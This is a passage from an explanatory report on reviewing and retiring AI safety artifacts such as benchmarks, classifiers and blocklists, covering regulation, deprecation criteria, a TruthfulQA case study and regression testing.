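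MLCommons, a membership organisation, plans to share the expense another way. Members' staff, outside volunteers and paid specialists would write new AILuminate prompts, whereas version 1.0 relied on contracted suppliers. Volunteers would make the prompts more varied, but someone has to check their work, so the saving may be smaller than it looks. MLCommons' members also include companies whose models it tests. These companies have a legitimate interest in a good benchmark but would also benefit commercially from an easy one, so there is good reason to publish the criteria for replacing prompts even though the prompts are secret.

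### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These are companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must review the framework at least once a year, update it "as appropriate", and describe in it the criteria that trigger an update. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

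These provisions require a review date, triggers and a reason for each material change. But a developer that reviews its framework and changes nothing does not have to publish a new justification, so outsiders may be unable to tell a careful review from a quick one. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. This is sensible, because a threshold based on computing power goes out of date when developers learn to train equally capable models with less.

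The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give each update to their safety and security framework a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must also assess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. These grounds can include serious incidents and safeguards that have become less effective.

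The code also covers the safety case for each model, which goes out of date faster. Signatories must update a model's report when they have grounds to think its justification has been materially undermined. For their most capable models, they generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Six months is still long compared with the gap between Anthropic's August Risk Report and the release of Mythos 5.2.

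Both sets of rules mainly concern frameworks and reports, and neither sets a review date for an individual classifier, blocklist or benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no regulation required anyone to reassess whether a benchmark was still valid. The EU code comes closer by requiring state-of-the-art model evaluations, which should discourage developers from relying on saturated tests. However, developers largely decide for themselves when a test is saturated.

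The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including how their moderation systems affect those risks. Platforms must also report indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. But an overall error rate can hide one bad blocklist entry. And because the law protects users in the EU, it would not have required Meta to check a Swahili slur list for Kenya.

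In the United States, the next deadlines come from voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could greatly improve upkeep if those standards let them ask who owns each classifier and test, when that person last reviewed it, and what changed as a result.

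## Retirement: when and how to withdraw an artifact

Deprecation is a public notice that people should no longer use an artifact, or part of it, for a stated purpose. Deleting the files without such a notice often achieves little. In April 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs meant to show celebrities, after an investigation found that it included private individuals. Less than two months later somebody uploaded the collection to a file-sharing site, and published papers have since used the data hundreds of times. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this and five other cases. Three of the six datasets disappeared with no explanation on their websites. Only the makers of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

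The makers of safety benchmarks have no settled practice either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them. One updates his benchmark regularly and estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes. The other four had changed nothing since publication and had no plans to. The sample is small and relied mainly on the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common this is. Several of the five also didn't know whether anyone used their benchmark, so they couldn't warn users if they retired it.

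### Criteria and process

San Joaquin and colleagues adapted the dataset framework to benchmarks and added seven criteria for deciding when to deprecate one. Two are saturation and contamination, and the other five are:

- **Statistical bias:** a model can score well by exploiting an imbalance in the answers.
- **Annotation errors:** too many of the official answers are wrong.
- **Task obsolescence:** the task no longer matters or is effectively solved.
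- **Invalidated assumptions:** a simplification behind the test no longer holds.
- **Semantic drift:** the meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

Partial deprecation withdraws or repairs the faulty part and keeps the rest. It often works for contamination and statistical bias, because the maker can remove leaked items or rebalance the answers. An obsolete task or a failed assumption usually calls for full deprecation. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how many there are.

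The process has three phases: assessment, report and notification. First, the maker or an outside body checks the benchmark against the criteria and asks its users for comments. The report then gives the reasons for retirement, the affected version, a timetable, any alternative, and advice on how to read old results. The notice should go out through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and catalogues should visibly mark the benchmark as retired, much as journals mark retracted articles.

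Much of this comes from Luccioni and colleagues, who propose a six-part report for withdrawing a dataset: the reasons for the withdrawal, a plan for carrying it out, an appeal procedure, a timetable, rules for later access, and a check by conferences that new papers don't use the dataset. Benchmarks are easier to replace than training datasets because testers can run the new version on existing models without retraining them.

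San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, which they consider outside the scope of their paper. They expect the criteria to work like case law, with each decision guiding later ones. Their sample report shows that a notice can itself go out of date. It describes a hypothetical partial deprecation of the original SWE-bench in November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned three months later.

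### Deprecation lists kept by public bodies

Some benchmarks no longer have a maker who could withdraw them. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose that public bodies keep lists of deprecated benchmarks, and describe how the EU's AI Office could do it. The Office would regularly review the benchmarks that developers use to test for dangerous capabilities, publish a report on each one it adds to the list, and notify national authorities. Developers selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a set date.

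A benchmark's makers could appeal, and a board of independent experts would take part in the process. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety institute urgently lists a chemistry test before telling the university group that built it. The group appeals and repairs the test to the institute's specifications, and the institute redirects users to the new version.

Neither the AI Office nor any other public body appears to have adopted such a list. The nearest proposal is a 2025 study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. It recommends using a set of benchmarks to identify the most capable models and phasing out saturated benchmarks every six months. This matters because classifying a model as a systemic risk brings stricter testing and oversight (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of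 AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*). The editors of both studies stress that the contents are the experts' opinions, not the Commission's position.

Unlike San Joaquin and colleagues, the experts use a numerical threshold. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. This rule is easy to apply but can identify saturation very late. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%, so the benchmark may never meet the threshold. The study lets the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, which requires judgement. The study's proposed set of benchmarks includes the coding test HumanEval, although the experts thought it plausible that this test was already saturated.

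The software for a list would be simple. LNDS's *Deprecate datasets*, a guide to a data catalogue in Luxembourg, describes a function that marks a dataset as unsuitable for new analyses but keeps it available for reference. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that sites hosting benchmarks collect a standard report from the makers and keep it at the dataset's permanent address. Deciding who may deprecate a benchmark against its makers' wishes is harder, and neither arrangement settles it.

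### The criteria applied to TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. In the original multiple-choice version, the model picks the true answer from a list. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), the researcher Alex Turner showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions, and told people to stop using that version. The table applies the seven criteria to it:

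| Criterion | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best model scores about 91% and the fifth best about 84% | No |
| Contamination | The questions are public, so exposure is likely | Unclear until someone tests models on new questions |
| Statistical bias | Cues in the answers alone can give 79.6% | Yes |
| Annotation errors | Needs a fresh check of the official answers | Unclear |
| Task obsolescence | People still ask chatbots about things that are widely misunderstood | No |
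| Invalidated assumptions | Large models used to do worse, but the most capable ones now tend to do best | Partly |
| Semantic drift | The true answer to a question about law or health can change | Unclear |

The two scores in the first row are calculated from the gap and saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues published. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford University page that preserves the results of 150 older models, also lists the test as not saturated. A reviewer could estimate the rate of annotation errors with fairly little work. If about a tenth of the answers are wrong, checking 120 randomly chosen questions would give the rate to within about five percentage points.

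Applying "partly" takes more judgement. When TruthfulQA came out, large models such as GPT-3 did worse on it because they were better at imitating human errors. By January 2025, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the most generally capable models often had the highest scores. One reviewer might conclude that the test now mostly measures knowledge and no longer belongs in safety reports. Another could reply that users benefit from true answers whatever produces them. The criteria include no rule for settling this, or for how many of the seven a benchmark has to meet.

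Partial deprecation is the best fit, because the clearest fault is in the answer options and the questions are still usable. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), from the benchmark's makers, takes much the same approach. It introduces a version with two answers per question and recommends it over the old one. Nearly all models score higher on the new version, so results from the two aren't comparable.

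The repair was incomplete. *Judging by the Cover*, a later audit, found that a basic statistical model could still tell true answers from false ones in the two-answer version without seeing the question. The model used six features of the text, including word count, hedging and whether the answer opened with a negation. The audit also gives a method for removing the pairs whose wording most clearly reveals the true answer, so a maintainer could partially deprecate the new version too.

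Notifying users of TruthfulQA's flaws has been harder than fixing them because many larger test collections include it. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a reader argued that someone should fund a second version and asked whether TruthfulQA's makers would endorse a better one and direct people to it. An outsider can build a successor, but users have little reason to switch without that endorsement.

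The old results are still worth keeping. A researcher could drop the questions that the decision tree gets right and compare the 150 models on the rest, because AIMS has each model's answer to each question and not just overall scores.

### Saturated tests as regression checks

A test that can't rank the best models may still detect when one of them gets worse. Suppose a model gives safe replies to 99.5% of 2,000 harmful requests, and its next version gives them to 97%. Unsafe replies have risen from 10 to 60. The standard error of the difference is

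√((0.995 × 0.005 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 2,000) = 0.0041,

so the fall of 0.025 is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. With 200 requests, the same fall would be only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 95% standard. A small saturated test is therefore much less useful for this purpose.

The comparison works only if the testers keep the grader and settings unchanged. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts did.

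A contaminated test is less useful for regression checks than a saturated one, because a model may keep refusing requests it saw in training even after it has become less careful with others. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't regressed, though a fall in the score is still a warning.

Old tests also help testers check their setup. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding proposal by the benchmark collection's maintainers, reports that people use the benchmarks to confirm they have set up a new model correctly and to investigate odd results. If a model that normally scores 98% on an easy test gets 60%, the setup is probably broken.

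Keeping tests usable costs money, however. Arcadia Impact wanted £90,000 for three months of work on a collection of more than 90 tests, or about £1,000 per test, though part of this would pay for adding new ones. Existing funding covered only 1.2 full-time-equivalent staff, and the maintainers thought they needed three. A team in that position can't keep every old test running and would do better to choose a few large ones that cover different harms.

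San Joaquin and colleagues define deprecation as avoiding a benchmark when evaluating current and future models, and suggest that blocking access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks would speed up retirement. Such a strict rule would give developers good reason to stop running old tests, including useful regression checks. A better deprecation notice would name the use it rules out, for example "do not use this test to rank models". That would fit the researchers' advice that deprecation lists should depend on the context of the evaluation.

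### Removing a rule whose reason is lost

Blocklist entries and policy clauses are riskier to remove than tests because they may still be preventing harm. If nobody recorded why an entry exists, a low match count can be misleading. Scammers who learn that a platform blocks a phrase will stop using it, so an effective entry can match almost nothing. They may return to the phrase soon after the platform deletes the entry.

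A sample of matches can also be too small to justify removing an entry. Suppose the entry matches 10,000 posts a month and moderators find no abuse in a random sample of 300. The true share of abuse could still be as high as 1%, or 100 posts a month. Missing that many may be acceptable for mild insults but not for threats of violence.

The owner can reduce the risk by removing the rule in stages. The software first stops acting on matches but continues to log them, and moderators read a sample. If abuse returns, the owner restores the rule and records the reason for the next reviewer. If it doesn't return within a period fixed in advance, the owner deletes the rule from the live system and keeps a copy. For a policy clause in a guard model's prompt, developers can first test the deletion in shadow mode, without affecting users.

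This procedure takes staff time and exposes some users to harm during the trial. Where a single missed post could lead to a death, the owner may reasonably keep a rule with no recorded reason. But if the owner keeps every unexplained rule on those grounds, people will continue to have harmless posts blocked. The case for a trial grows stronger the longer the owner keeps such a rule.

### Who benefits from a retirement

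A developer can also use retirement to make its model look safer. Suppose that on ten tests, a model gives unsafe replies at rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the developer retires the two tests with the worst results, the average falls to 4.5%, although the model is no safer. Keeping a flawed test that understates the rate of unsafe replies has a similar effect.

The stated reason for a withdrawal may not help outsiders judge the motive. The makers of MegaFace, another face photograph dataset, announced that it had met its goals and would be a burden to maintain. Luccioni and colleagues note that the announcement seems to have come shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested that the dataset might break privacy law. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over. Both explanations could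 be true, but neither answered the criticism of the datasets. Luccioni and colleagues accept that fear of lawsuits may limit what a maker can disclose.

Retirement rules written before the results are known offer some protection. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the design stage what will happen once the benchmark can no longer distinguish the leading models. A developer could also publish its newest model's score on each test it retires, so readers can see whether the model was doing well or badly at the time.

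Developers retire many benchmarks without deciding to, by no longer mentioning them. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) found that benchmarks known to be saturated appeared less often in recent reports on frontier models. This is partly true by definition, since one reason for classing a benchmark as saturated was that it had a stronger successor. Silent retirement leaves no record of when or why a benchmark was dropped, and it can leave smaller developers with no frontier scores to compare theirs with. Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, but recent frontier models have no published scores on either.

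### Five ways to end an artifact's use

| End | When it is suitable | What users of old results need |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The need remains but the artifact is faulty | Some models tested on both versions, and a list of the old results that no longer hold |
| Demotion to a regression check | The test is sound but can't rank the best models | The same items, grader and settings, and a warning not to use the scores for ranking |
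| Archiving | Nobody needs new results | The items, grader, individual answers and deprecation report at a permanent address |
| Transfer to a new owner | The artifact is useful but its owner can't maintain it | Continuous version numbers, and a copy of the last version from the old owner |
| Shutdown | The artifact does harm, or its owner won't run it any longer | Long notice, and time to rescore important material before the end |

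Replacement is the usual choice for benchmarks, but *EvalSafetyGap* points out that each new test must be built, adopted and standardised. It also finds no good estimate of whether benchmarks are wearing out faster than before, so there is little basis for a standard retirement age.

A benchmark can be demoted automatically. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a benchmark's weight in an overall score by multiplying three factors: how well it separates models, how many models have taken it, and how recent those models are. As the leading models' scores converge, the first factor approaches zero and so does the weight, but the old results stay on record. This suits a ranking, but a safety team should still watch each old test separately, because a serious failure on a test with almost no weight would barely change the overall score.

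Archives of dangerous material need access rules because a retired biology test or a set of working jailbreaks could help an attacker even when it no longer measures anything. Luccioni and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a laboratory withdraws six million face photographs but keeps one copy, open only to approved researchers who study the dataset's effects.

Transferring an artifact to a new owner can keep it alive, as Dynabench's move to MLCommons did, but the new owner may run it differently. Inspect Evals now belongs to the London non-profit Generality Labs, which accepts code changes only from approved contributors, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Other people can keep tests in their own repositories and list them in the Inspect Evals register. The register links each test to a fixed version of its code, so later edits don't affect users, but they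 can still lose access if the author deletes the repository.

Retirement is hardest on researchers when a hosted classifier shuts down, as with Perspective API, because they can't keep a copy to run themselves. When a platform deletes a faulty blocklist entry, the users already penalised because of that entry need the most help. The platform should search for posts that the entry removed, restore the harmless ones and cancel the strikes, since many of those users will never have appealed.
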